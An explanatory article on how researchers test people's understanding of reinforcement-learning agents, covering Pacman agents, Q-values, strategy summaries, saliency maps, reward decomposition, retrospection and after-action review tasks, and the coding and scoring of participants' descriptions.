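# Asking users to reconstruct how a reinforcement-learning agent behaves, and testing whether their trust fits its ability

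## Reinforcement-learning agents and the people who must judge them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make decisions in sequence. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to maximise its total reward. Because nobody writes the resulting strategy down, people who use, supervise or repair the agent have to work out from its behaviour what it does and how far to rely on it. To test how well people do this, researchers use a retrospection task, in which people watch an agent at work and then describe its strategy. Many studies also test whether people trust the agent as far as its ability warrants.

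### States, rewards and Q-values

Research in this area often uses the arcade game Pacman, which makes a simple example. The player steers Pacman through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which an ordinary pill earns 10 points and a power pill 50. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue for a while, during which Pacman can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession.

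A *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. For these agents it was the last four frames of the screen, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame would not show which way the ghosts were moving. An *action* is one of the options open to the agent, here nine joystick positions. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward function* is the scoring rule, and training maximises its long-run total. By default, the reward is the rise in the game score.

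*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the *Q-value* Q(s, a) as an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, a reward on the second counts 0.9 times its value, a reward on the third 0.9² times, and so on. The Pacman agents have a neural network that outputs a Q-value for every action, and their policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

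Suppose Pacman, on its last life, stands at a junction. An ordinary pill is one step to the left, but a ghost will catch Pacman straight afterwards. A power pill is three moves to the right, and two moves beyond it is a ghost that will be blue by then. The left turn has a Q-value of 10. The right turn, counting only the power pill and the blue ghost, has a Q-value of 0.9² × 50 + 0.9⁴ × 200, or about 172. The agent goes right, although that earns nothing for two moves. The game score contains no penalty for dying, so the left turn is bad only because a captured Pacman collects nothing more. Huber and colleagues note that agents trained on the plain score learn to avoid ghosts in this indirect way.

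Reinforcement-learning agents are hard to understand partly because their rewards can be delayed. Someone who sees Pacman ignore a pill has to guess at a reward that may come much later, or not at all if a ghost cuts Pacman off. Because training maximises the reward over a whole game, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked participants to identify a Pacman agent's goal rather than predict its next move (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning).

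Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that people cannot review an agent's behaviour in all possible states, and that raw recordings are a poor substitute. A recording of a self-driving car may show it sitting in traffic for an hour, and a bored viewer may stop watching before the car does anything informative.

Looking inside the program does not help much either. In some older planning systems, programmers stated the agent's goals explicitly, but a trained network contains only numerical weights. Researchers write the reward function, but even that can mislead. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained one Pacman agent without giving extra weight to any kind of reward. It concentrated on ordinary pills, the least valuable item, because the maze contains so many of them. To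 find out what their agents preferred, the researchers had to study Q-values and actions over several full games.

An agent still in training is even harder to interpret, because it tries some actions only to find out what reward they bring. *Grounding Insight* (2026) re-examines 816 statements from people who had observed such agents and reports that observers often mistook this exploration for randomness or lack of a goal.

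### Mental models

A viewer forms a mental model of the agent, an internal picture of how it works. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter, Norman argues that people form such models of whatever they interact with and use them to explain and predict. Norman distinguishes four things: the target system, an accurate "conceptual model" of it that designers or teachers devise, the user's mental model, and the scientist's conception of that mental model. In these studies, the agent is the target system, and the researchers' account of its strategy is the conceptual model. Researchers can infer a participant's mental model only from what the participant writes or does, so their conclusions about it are, in Norman's phrase, "a model of a model".

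Norman did not expect mental models to be accurate. They are incomplete and unstable, and people confuse one device with another and have trouble "running" a model in their heads to see what it implies. The people he watched using pocket calculators cleared the machine before every new problem, often with several presses, though only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing. The habit took little effort and saved them from having to remember which type needed it.

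A wrong model can have worse consequences than that. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) describes householders who think a thermostat works like a tap, with a higher setting making the furnace work harder. They turn it up high to warm the house quickly. In most household systems, however, the furnace runs at a constant rate until the room reaches the set temperature, so the habit wastes fuel without warming the house any faster.

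People also form mental models of learning agents, often in human terms. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked people about an agent learning its way around a small grid world. One observer answered, "It is trying to avoid the ice", and another thought the agent had memorised which tiles not to step on. Whether such a mental model is good enough depends on what the person has to do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) suggest a rough scale in which a good mental model lets a person understand the system's behaviour and a very good one lets them predict it.

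For users, predicting what the agent will do often matters most. The driver of an autonomous car needs to anticipate when the car will hand back control, and a clinician needs to know whether an agent's recommended treatment plan fits the patient's preferences. An overseer needs a mental model that still works when something goes wrong. Gentner's example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators saw high pressure in the coolant, inferred that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts out. The coolant level was so low that the coolant was turning to steam, which raised the pressure. The instrument reading was correct, but the operators lacked the model that would have explained it. A developer needs to know which goals the agent has learned from its reward function, because an agent that has learned the wrong ones may need retraining.

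### Four aids to understanding

Researchers usually add some form of explanation to the raw recordings and test whether it improves participants' mental model of the agent. Global explanations, such as strategy summaries, convey the agent's overall strategy, while local ones, such as saliency maps, reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations, concern a single decision.

**Strategy summaries.** A strategy summary is a short set of clips or states that shows how an agent behaves overall, much like the highlight reel that a sports scout compiles. The difficulty lies in choosing the clips. Amir and Amir count a state as important if the choice of action there makes a large difference to what follows. A driver who misses one turning in a city may arrive at much the same time by taking the next, but a driver who misses a motorway exit may lose a great deal. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS,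 measures this with the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = (highest Q-value in state s) − (lowest Q-value in state s)

Their Pacman had at most four moves. With invented Q-values for two states, the score works out as follows.

| State | Left | Up | Right | Down | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet crossroads, no ghost near | 212 | 210 | 208 | 205 | 212 − 205 = 7 |
| Crossroads with a ghost just to the right | 260 | 180 | 20 | 150 | 260 − 20 = 240 |

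Only the second state goes into the summary. In the original study, the algorithm ran through 50 simulated games and kept the five highest-scoring moments, each shown in a clip of 40 consecutive states to give viewers context. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also compares each candidate with the most similar state already in the summary, to avoid repeating near-identical moments such as escapes from a ghost.

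The score depends on the set of actions, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. Huber and colleagues' agent had nine joystick positions, some of which overlap. An agent may almost never try some of these actions, and their Q-values can then be arbitrarily low. If the quiet crossroads had one such action with a meaningless value of −100, its importance would jump to 312 and it would displace the dangerous crossroads, where the ghost is. Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which gives 2 for the quiet crossroads and 80 for the dangerous one. But this version gives a low score when two interchangeable actions are both excellent. Both versions also rely on the agent's own Q-values. If the network has not learned that a ghost is dangerous, those values will lie close together, and the viewer may never see the clip that would have exposed the flaw.

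A **saliency map** is an overlay that marks the parts of the input that most influenced a decision. Anderson and colleagues described it to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". One way to make one is to alter part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Anderson and colleagues did this with whole objects in a small strategy game, for example by turning a friendly unit into an enemy or changing its health by 30 per cent. Huber and colleagues instead traced the network's output back to individual pixels, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that had contributed to it.

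A map of this kind shows where the influence came from but leaves the viewer to guess why it mattered. It may also not be specific to the action. Huber and colleagues scrambled the network's layers to check that their maps depended on what the network had learned, and found that they did only partly. The maps depended too little on the last layers, so they did not distinguish between actions.

**Reward decomposition.** This display splits the expected reward into named kinds. During training the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c, and it chooses actions by their sum:

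Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all kinds c

Septon and colleagues used four kinds of reward for Pacman, covering ordinary pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. At the junction described earlier, the 172 for turning right would appear as a bar of about 41 for power pills and another of about 131 for blue ghosts, while the left turn would have a single bar of 10 for ordinary pills. The viewer can see that the agent turns right more for the prospect of eating a ghost than for the power pill.

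Septon and colleagues consider this more faithful than a saliency map, because the agent chooses its actions using the numbers in the bars, while a saliency map is reconstructed after training. Those numbers can still be inaccurate predictions of what will happen. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, the bars for many attacks on enemies showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly units, though the trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit when it had an alternative. The researchers traced this to how the agent had learned. The method also depends on designers finding kinds of reward that are meaningful to the viewer.

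Counterfactual explanations show why an agent took one action rather than another by presenting a slightly altered state in which it would have taken the other. If Pacman moves right, the explanation might be a picture of the same maze with Pacman or a ghost in a different place, in which the agent would move left. Generating a believable picture is hard. Saulières compares two methods on this example. One produced a maze from which Pacman had disappeared, which does little to explain why the agent would turn left. The other put Pacman safely in the left part of the maze. Counterfactual states are still uncommon, and Saulières found only five works that use them to explain an agent's actions.

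In practice, an experiment on local explanations always partly tests global ones too, because the experimenters must choose which states to show with maps or bars. For this reason, Huber and colleagues left out a "saliency maps only" condition and compared maps on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries with maps on randomly sampled ones.

### How a typical study runs

The experiment by Huber and colleagues has the same parts as most others. They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to four conditions, which differed in the type of summary and in whether they included saliency maps. Participants first answered questions about themselves and their experience with Pacman and AI. They then read a tutorial on the rules, played the game, and took a quiz that they had to answer perfectly before continuing. A second quiz covered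 the videos and, for those who would see them, the saliency maps.

Participants then watched a summary of one agent, made up of five clips of about three seconds each. A black mask hid the score so that participants couldn't use it to judge how well the agent was doing. In the retrospection task, they described the agent's strategy in their own words and picked, from a list of six objects, up to three that they thought mattered most to it. They also rated their confidence and gave their reasons. After doing this for three agents in random order, they rated how satisfied they were with the videos.

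Next, in the trust task, participants saw the summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. The researchers used these choices to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do. The session ended with a second round of satisfaction ratings.

Septon and colleagues asked participants to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised and to explain their reasoning in free text. In two-hour laboratory sessions, Anderson and colleagues had 124 students predict the agent's choice at 14 decision points and then describe its method.

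Saulières counted 238 papers focused on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 55 tested their method with users. Most of the evidence comes from agents that play small games, for practical reasons. Huber and colleagues chose Pacman because its rules are easy to explain and it allows different strategies. Anderson and colleagues built their own game after considering commercial ones such as StarCraft II, where an agent has an estimated 10²⁶ possible actions and two viewers may notice entirely different decisions. A small game lets every participant judge the same few choices, but it also means that studies seldom include the drivers and clinicians who motivate the research.

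## What a retrospective account of an agent measures

Psychologists used retrospection tasks to study how people think long before researchers showed people clips of Pacman agents. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a retrospection task as one in which participants describe their reasoning after carrying out a task, such as diagnosing a fault. For example, a technician who has just found a broken pump might explain how they found it, perhaps while watching a video of themselves at work.

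Huber and colleagues based their Pacman task partly on this recommendation, but their participants had not played the games in the clips, so they described the agent's behaviour instead of their own reasoning. In a retrospection task in this field, someone who has watched an agent act states what it was doing, what it was trying to achieve, or which things around it mattered to its decisions. Hoffman and colleagues list a closer match to this task, called self-explanation or "teach-back", in which learners put their understanding of a system into words.

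The change makes the answers easier to check. Researchers can compare a participant's account with the agent's reward function, Q-values and behaviour in other games, whereas nobody has an independent record of how the technician reasoned.

### Forms of the task

In the simplest version of the task, participants answer an open question about the agent's strategy. They choose what to mention, so an unprompted remark that the agent heads for power pills is good evidence that they noticed it. An omission is harder to interpret, because someone who does not mention ghosts may have missed the agent's reaction to them or thought it too obvious to write down.

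A list of options solves part of that problem, because every participant considers the same things. The Pacman study listed six objects: Pacman, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. But someone who picks three at random will include any given object half the time. The choice also doesn't show the participant's reason. Two people may both pick power pills, one believing that the agent seeks the 50 points and the other that it seeks to eat blue ghosts. Asking for reasons, as Huber and colleagues did, can distinguish these beliefs.

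Other researchers question people during a replay. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a revised version of Hoffman and colleagues' paper, describes experiments with a strategy game in which the researchers paused the replay every few decisions. Participants predicted the agent's next action, watched it, described what the agent had done and explained why. The researchers also asked why the agent had not chosen differently. This method produces more detail, but about single decisions. A participant may explain each decision well without combining them into an overall strategy.

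### After-action review

The most structured form of retrospective account is the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader asks the group what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why it happened and what they should do differently. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for a single person who has to judge whether to rely on an agent.

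A facilitator first explains the rules of the evaluation and the agent's objectives. In Dodge and colleagues' first study, participants then went through this loop once every three decisions:

1. They said what they thought should happen in the next few rounds.
2. They watched those rounds and described what actually happened.
3. They explained why it had happened and noted anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. Only then did they see the agent's own explanation of its latest decision.
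4. They said whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.

Describing what happened and explaining why both count as retrospection here. The question about what should happen elicits the participant's own view of good play, and the question about letting the agent decide is about reliance. A researcher assessing mental models has to analyze these answers separately.

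Dodge and colleagues tried the process with 11 students who knew real-time strategy games but had taken no classes in AI. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When the facilitator asked what should happen, most participants talked about what could happen. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the questions improved anyone's understanding.

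Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, made that comparison with 65 people. Everyone watched the same game and saw the same diagram of the agent's predicted futures. They all predicted the agent's next move and later said what it had just done. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and they answered similar questions about every problem they reported. The researchers knew of ten bugs in the agent's predictions. In one type, the agent predicted that a base would regain health, which the game's rules do not allow.

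Participants in the AAR/AI group reported an average of 13.2 problems each, against 6.3 in the other group. People who report more problems will find more bugs even by guessing, but the AAR/AI group's reports were also more accurate. About 18 per cent matched a real bug, against 12 per cent in the other group. On average, participants in the AAR/AI group found 23 per cent of the ten bugs, and those in the other group found 8 per cent.

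The extra questions evidently changed what people noticed, so their answers reflect more than what they would have understood without the questions. We cannot tell from the experiment which part of the process made the difference, because the AAR/AI group also had to work through the diagram one row at a time and could label the bugs they found. Spotting an impossible forecast in a diagram is also a different skill from describing a strategy.

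Researchers have since built software around the method. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, added visual tools for agents in more complex environments. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission from the human's and the agent's points of view side by side and lets the human ask a language model questions. In one example, an agent keeps chopping wood although its human partner already has enough to build the whole house, and the human asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in. The language model answers from a document that describes how the agent makes decisions. A tool like this may well help people understand an agent, but it makes their understanding harder to measure, because a participant who gives a correct account may only have read the model's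 answer, without working anything out from the replay.

### Other ways to bring out a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for eliciting mental models, including retrospection. The table gives the main methods, with the strengths and weaknesses these researchers attribute to each.

| Method | What the participant does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospection | Describes their reasoning after a task, sometimes with a replay | Gives rich detail or a quick impression; explaining also helps people learn | People can overestimate their understanding; transcripts take a long time to analyse |
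| Thinking aloud | Talks while doing the task | Gives rich detail | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Structured interview | Answers a researcher's questions | Lets the researcher probe chosen points | Depends heavily on the interviewer's skill |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Shows how the person relates concepts | Gives little information about events or processes |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to their own belief | Quick | People can overestimate their understanding |
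| Glitch detection | Looks for errors in an explanation | Helps people discover faults in their own model | Researchers must build in the errors, and people may argue away their own mistakes |
| Prediction | Says what the system will do in test cases | Quick | Researchers need a good reason for their choice of cases |
| Diagramming | Draws concepts and the relations between them | Rich and thorough | Can be slow |
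| ShadowBox | Judges an explanation, then compares notes with an expert's | Quick | May not bring out the whole model |

Most experiments on reinforcement-learning agents use only a few of these methods. Dodge and Burnett (2020) explain that many of them are essentially qualitative, and that retrospection and prediction seemed best suited to a quantitative study. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, used a task close to the nearest-neighbour one. Nine people watched an animation of an agent playing and picked the matching path from six candidates. This tests whether people can recognise a pattern of behaviour, which they may be able to do even if they can't describe it.

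Hoffman and colleagues also recommend "cued retrospection", in which the researcher asks specific questions straight after the task, such as what the main steps of the system are or in what circumstances it might make a bad decision. The second question is especially useful with a trained agent because participants have to go beyond the clips they have seen to answer it.

### Five questions about one clip

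The differences between these tasks are easiest to see in an example. In training, Huber and colleagues rewarded one of their agents, the Power pill agent, only for eating power pills. Suppose a clip shows this agent just after it has eaten one, so the ghosts are blue. At the next junction, a blue ghost is close by on the left, but Pacman turns right, towards another power pill.

| Task | What the researcher asks | A good answer |
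|---|---|---|
| Retrospection | (After the clip) What is the agent's strategy, and what matters most to it? | It collects power pills and does not bother to chase blue ghosts |
| Action prediction | (With the clip stopped at the junction) Which way will Pacman go? | Right |
| Goal identification | Was this agent trained to score as many points as possible, to eat power pills or to avoid ghosts? | To eat power pills |
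| What would have to change | What change to the maze would make Pacman turn left? | Moving the power pill to the left-hand side |
| Thinking aloud | (While the clip plays for the first time) What is going through your mind? | No single right answer |

Action prediction is the easiest of these to mark. But a participant who guesses at this junction has an even chance of being correct, and one who wrongly thinks Pacman is running away from the ghost will also give the correct answer, "right". A retrospective account would expose that mistake. So would asking what would have to change for Pacman to go the other way, because this participant would probably suggest removing the ghost.

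Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare several of these tasks. They note that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting the next one may reveal little about its larger plan. Goal identification, the task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, avoids this problem, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal on the list. An intermediate option is to ask users what the agent is trying to do over the next few moves. Gyevnar and Towers think this would be useful to developers, but they know of no objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal. If users are asked what would have to change for the agent to act differently, researchers can easily check the answer by running the agent in the altered state, but finding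 the smallest change that works takes much more computation.

Gyevnar and Towers treat Huber and colleagues' strategy question as an example of goal identification. Identifying an agent's goal overlaps with identifying its strategy, but the goal does not determine the strategy. Septon and colleagues' agent, for instance, could earn far more from a blue ghost than from an ordinary pill, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills. A participant could identify this agent's goal correctly and still be wrong about how it plays.

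Each task also limits which explanations researchers can test with it. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation cannot include the agent's next action if participants have to predict it, and that a counterfactual explanation will usually reveal what would have to change. Retrospection has a milder form of this problem. If a reward-decomposition display has a tall bar labelled "power pills", participants can copy the label into their description without understanding much about the agent.

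Thinking aloud differs from retrospection mainly in its timing. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who talked while making a decision said more than people who reported afterwards, and gave more insight into the intermediate steps. But someone watching an agent has no decision of their own to describe, and a three-second Pacman clip leaves hardly any time to talk.

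### Can people report what they know?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to believe what people say about their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced their response, or knew about it but did not realise its effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, using general theories about why people do things, rather than by looking inward.

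Nisbett and Wilson's argument rested partly on comparing participants' explanations with those of outside observers. If observers explain a response the same way as the people who made it, those people may have had no inside knowledge to draw on. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that this test is confounded, because the two groups would also agree if the participants knew their real reasons and the observers guessed them correctly. It also criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective.

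Ericsson and Simon were more optimistic in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that reports are inaccurate when researchers ask for information that participants never paid attention to, because participants then have to infer an answer instead of remembering one. On this view, a report can be good evidence if the researcher asks about information the participant did pay attention to.

Participants are inferring how an agent behaves rather than reporting on their own minds, so Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion does not directly undermine their accounts. But the habit that Nisbett and Wilson described is a danger here too. Anyone who knows Pacman can write that the agent "avoids ghosts and eats as many pills as it can" without having learned anything from the clips. Researchers could estimate how much of an account comes from such general knowledge by asking people who know the game,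 but have not seen the agent, to describe how it probably plays. Using agents with unusual goals also helps, because a description of sensible Pacman play is likely to be wrong about an agent that gains nothing from eating ghosts.

Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply fully when researchers ask participants how they reached their answers. Someone who says that the saliency map helped may be giving a plausible reason for a judgement they would have made without it. Comparing groups with and without the maps is a more reliable way to find out whether the maps help.

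In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) paired a person in virtual reality with agents that learned to warn of a recurring hazard. The person usually waited for one agent's signal before moving, but often moved before the other's. The researchers judged that these measurements were not enough to show how the person was using either signal, and also analysed notes the person wrote in breaks between the five-minute trials. The only participant was a member of the research team with a deep understanding of the task, so the notes provide little evidence of what an ordinary user could report.

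Ericsson and Simon's argument applies more directly, because people watching an agent can remember only what they paid attention to. A viewer who never noticed the cherry cannot recall whether Pacman reacted to it. If cherries appear on a list of objects, the viewer has to infer an answer, so a participant mentioning something unprompted is usually stronger evidence than ticking it on a list.

### Hard cases

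Some people can work well with a system but cannot explain it. *Measures for explainable AI* cites an experiment with a simulated industrial process in which operators could perform well while their understanding was limited or wrong. In another study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. A poor account therefore does not prove that a person has no useful mental model. For this reason, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

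A participant may also form a mental model only because someone asks for one. Hoffman and colleagues note that explaining something helps people understand it, which makes retrospection useful for training but complicates its use as a measurement. Many viewers might watch five Pacman clips without wondering about the agent's strategy. After describing one agent, participants know what to look for in the next. Huber and colleagues randomised the order of the agents, which stops this practice effect from favouring any one of them. Comparisons between groups are also fair if every group gets the same questions. The scores still show what people can work out when prompted, which may be more than they would notice in everyday use.

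Participants who describe how they themselves would play are harder to deal with. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes this as a normal part of learning about a system, because users imagine doing the system's work themselves. One of Dodge and colleagues' participants found the after-action questions unhelpful, believing that experience with strategy games was enough to understand the agent. If the agent plays like a person, such a participant will describe it well without having observed it closely. The same description will be wrong for an agent that plays strangely, so a study needs at least one agent whose behaviour would surprise an experienced player. It also helps to ask separately what the agent did and what it should have done, as the after-action review does.

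An account given from memory measures recall as well as understanding. Participants can describe only what they noticed and retained, so a vague answer may mean that they understood the agent but forgot the details. If the clip is still on screen, they can check their ideas and look again at things they missed, but they can also just narrate it, writing that Pacman "goes left and then eats a pill" without stating any strategy. Dodge and colleagues' index cards were a compromise, since participants could consult their own notes and didn't have to memorise every decision. The choice of version depends on the users being studied. A developer investigating a fault can replay the recording as often as necessary, but a driver has to rely on what they remember of how the car usually behaves.

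## Scoring free descriptions of an agent's strategy

Somebody has to interpret free descriptions before they can be scored, unlike choices from a list, which a program can score. Researchers usually do this by content analysis. They agree on a list of codes, each standing for one idea, such as "the agent prefers large targets", and label every answer with the codes that fit it. They can then count how many people expressed each idea, or assign points to each code and add up a score for each person.

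In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe each step of this process for the strategy-game experiment they had first reported a year earlier. Their agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision point it had to attack something in one quadrant. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. After destroying something, the tank moved to a new map with its remaining health.

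None of the 124 students had taken a course in AI, and 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Each of four groups of about 31 saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The students gave a reason for each of 14 predictions, then saw what the agent did along with any explanation their group received. For the final question, they described "the steps in the agent's approach or method" in a few sentences.

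### From answers to codes

Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, separately marked passages that seemed to reveal a participant's mental model. They compared notes and drafted a list of codes, which two of them revised. Two researchers then independently coded the same 20 per cent of the answers, or about 25. Their agreement was high, so one researcher coded the rest.

They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that both coders assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned:

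J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose both coders label an answer "consistent", "maximises score" and "attacks enemies", but the first adds "forward looking" and the second adds "paranoid". They share three of the five codes used, so J = 3/5 = 0.6. With 18 codes on the list, they also agree that 13 do not apply. Counting those would raise their agreement to 16 out of 18, or 89 per cent. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) chose the Jaccard index for this reason in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. They assigned about two of 72 codes to each text, so about 97 per cent of the codes were absent from any one text, and agreement on those absences would have far outweighed agreement on the codes present.

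Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each find a rare idea in five of 100 answers, but only three of those answers are the same, they agree on 96 answers. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5 per cent. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, and the Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43. Because the measures can differ this much when a code is rare, *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends interpreting several together.

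Anderson and colleagues' two coders reached 90.2 per cent agreement on the Jaccard index, which is very good, but this figure covers all the codes together. The paranoia code, discussed below, applied to only eight of the 124 answers, so a sample of 25 would contain one or two of them. We can't tell from the overall figure whether a second coder would have picked out the same eight.

High agreement can also come from making codes superficial. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required a kappa of 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for its 220 narrow ones, because insisting on very high reliability can reduce validity. Anderson and colleagues, for example, told coders to score "attacks enemies rather than friends" somewhat like a keyword search for "friend" and "enemy", provided that the participant stated a general rule. Coders will easily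 agree on that, but a participant could write such a rule about almost any war game.

### From codes to points

The researchers set the point values after the two coders had reached agreement but before anyone coded the full set of answers. They started from four concepts they wanted participants to understand, each worth 25 points: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The last concept has two halves worth 12.5 points each. Anderson and colleagues report 18 codes, but the appendix to the journal version lists 25, including several that only flag a feature of the answer.

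| Points | What the participant wrote |
|---|---|
| +25 each | The agent follows a consistent policy; it maximises its score; it attacks enemies rather than friends |
| +12.5 each | It prefers large forts to small ones; it prefers healthier enemies to weaker ones |
| +10 each | It does little to protect allies or declines to attack an enemy tank; it is "paranoid" about living too long |
| +5 each | It turns reckless when it is about to die; it acts with later moves in mind; it neglects allies because it may die before paying the penalty |
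| 0 | Mentions distance; cites a particular decision; expresses uncertainty; judges the agent by what a human ought to do |
| −2 | Describes only particular decisions, with no general rule |
| −5 each | The agent treats score as one input among others; it fears forts that pose no threat; it picks off weak targets; it protects its allies. Also any other misunderstanding of the rules, the agent's behaviour or the explanation |
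| −15 each | It pursues some goal other than score; it preserves its own tank as much as possible |

The remaining code marked answers that gave point values for specific actions, and the appendix shows no points for it.

For example, a participant might write, "The AI always picks the enemy that will give it the most points, usually a big fort, and never shoots its friends. It also tries hard to keep its own tank alive." This answer would earn 25 points each for consistency, maximising score and attacking enemies, and 12.5 for large forts. It would lose 15 for self-preservation, for a total of 72.5.

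Anderson and colleagues describe the bonuses and deductions as small, but two of the deductions are larger than the reward for noticing that the agent prefers large forts. They tried several other values for the bonuses and deductions and found little effect on the comparison between groups. They do not report varying the 25 points for each main concept, which matters more.

### What the descriptions showed

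Participants who saw both aids scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = .005). The published analysis of variance implies a gap of about 23 points, slightly less than the value of one main concept, and a standard deviation of about 31 points within the groups, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. Neither aid alone improved scores significantly over no aid.

When the researchers then pooled the groups, the half of the participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, outscored the other half (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = .086). The test statistics correspond to differences of about 0.46 standard deviations for reward bars and 0.31 for saliency maps, so the two effects are closer than the significance labels suggest. The group with both aids also counts in both comparisons, and it could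 see four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency-only group saw one.

Much of the advantage of reward bars seems to come from a single code, worth 25 points, for writing that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. About 62 people saw bars and about 62 did not, so this code alone put those who saw them about 10 points ahead on average. Their total lead was about 14 points, assuming scores were equally spread out in all four groups. The tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of "the score it will receive in the future", so some participants may have earned these points by repeating what the tutorial told them.

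Other differences between the groups are weaker evidence. Nine of the 13 people who wrote that the agent looks ahead had seen reward bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed its recklessness near death had seen saliency maps. For each of these splits, a fair coin would produce one at least as lopsided in the same direction about one time in seven.

Experience with strategy games correlated with higher description scores among people who saw no explanation (r = 0.44) and those who saw only saliency maps (0.31), but not among those who saw only reward bars (−0.02) or both aids (−0.19). These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 31 people. They fit the idea that experienced players use general knowledge of the genre to fill gaps in what they have observed, and that reward bars make this less necessary.

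### The agent's paranoia

The most interesting thing in the descriptions was a flaw in the agent, the exaggerated penalties for harming friends that appeared in its reward bars. Anderson and colleagues called this paranoia. It came from SARSA, the method that trained the agent. After each move, SARSA adjusts the Q-value for each kind of reward c as follows:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

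Here R_c is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate (0.1) and γ is the discount factor (0.9). The important term is a′, the action the agent will actually take next. During training the agent acted at random to explore, 90 per cent of the time at first and 10 per cent by the end. So a′ was sometimes a random attack on a friend, and SARSA included the damage in the value of the preceding move.

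If the next map has two enemies and two friends, and hitting a friend loses the agent 100 points, an agent that explores 10 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a friend there. The friendly-damage Q-value of a sensible attack on the current map therefore includes 0.9 × 0.05 × (−100) = −4.5 points, and later maps add more. If the agent explores 90 per cent of the time, the figure is −40.5. After training, the agent stopped exploring but kept the Q-values it had learned. Those values still penalised survival, because a longer life had meant more chances to hurt friends. The participant with the highest score for the final description noticed that by the third decision the agent had "assigned a positive point value to destroying itself".

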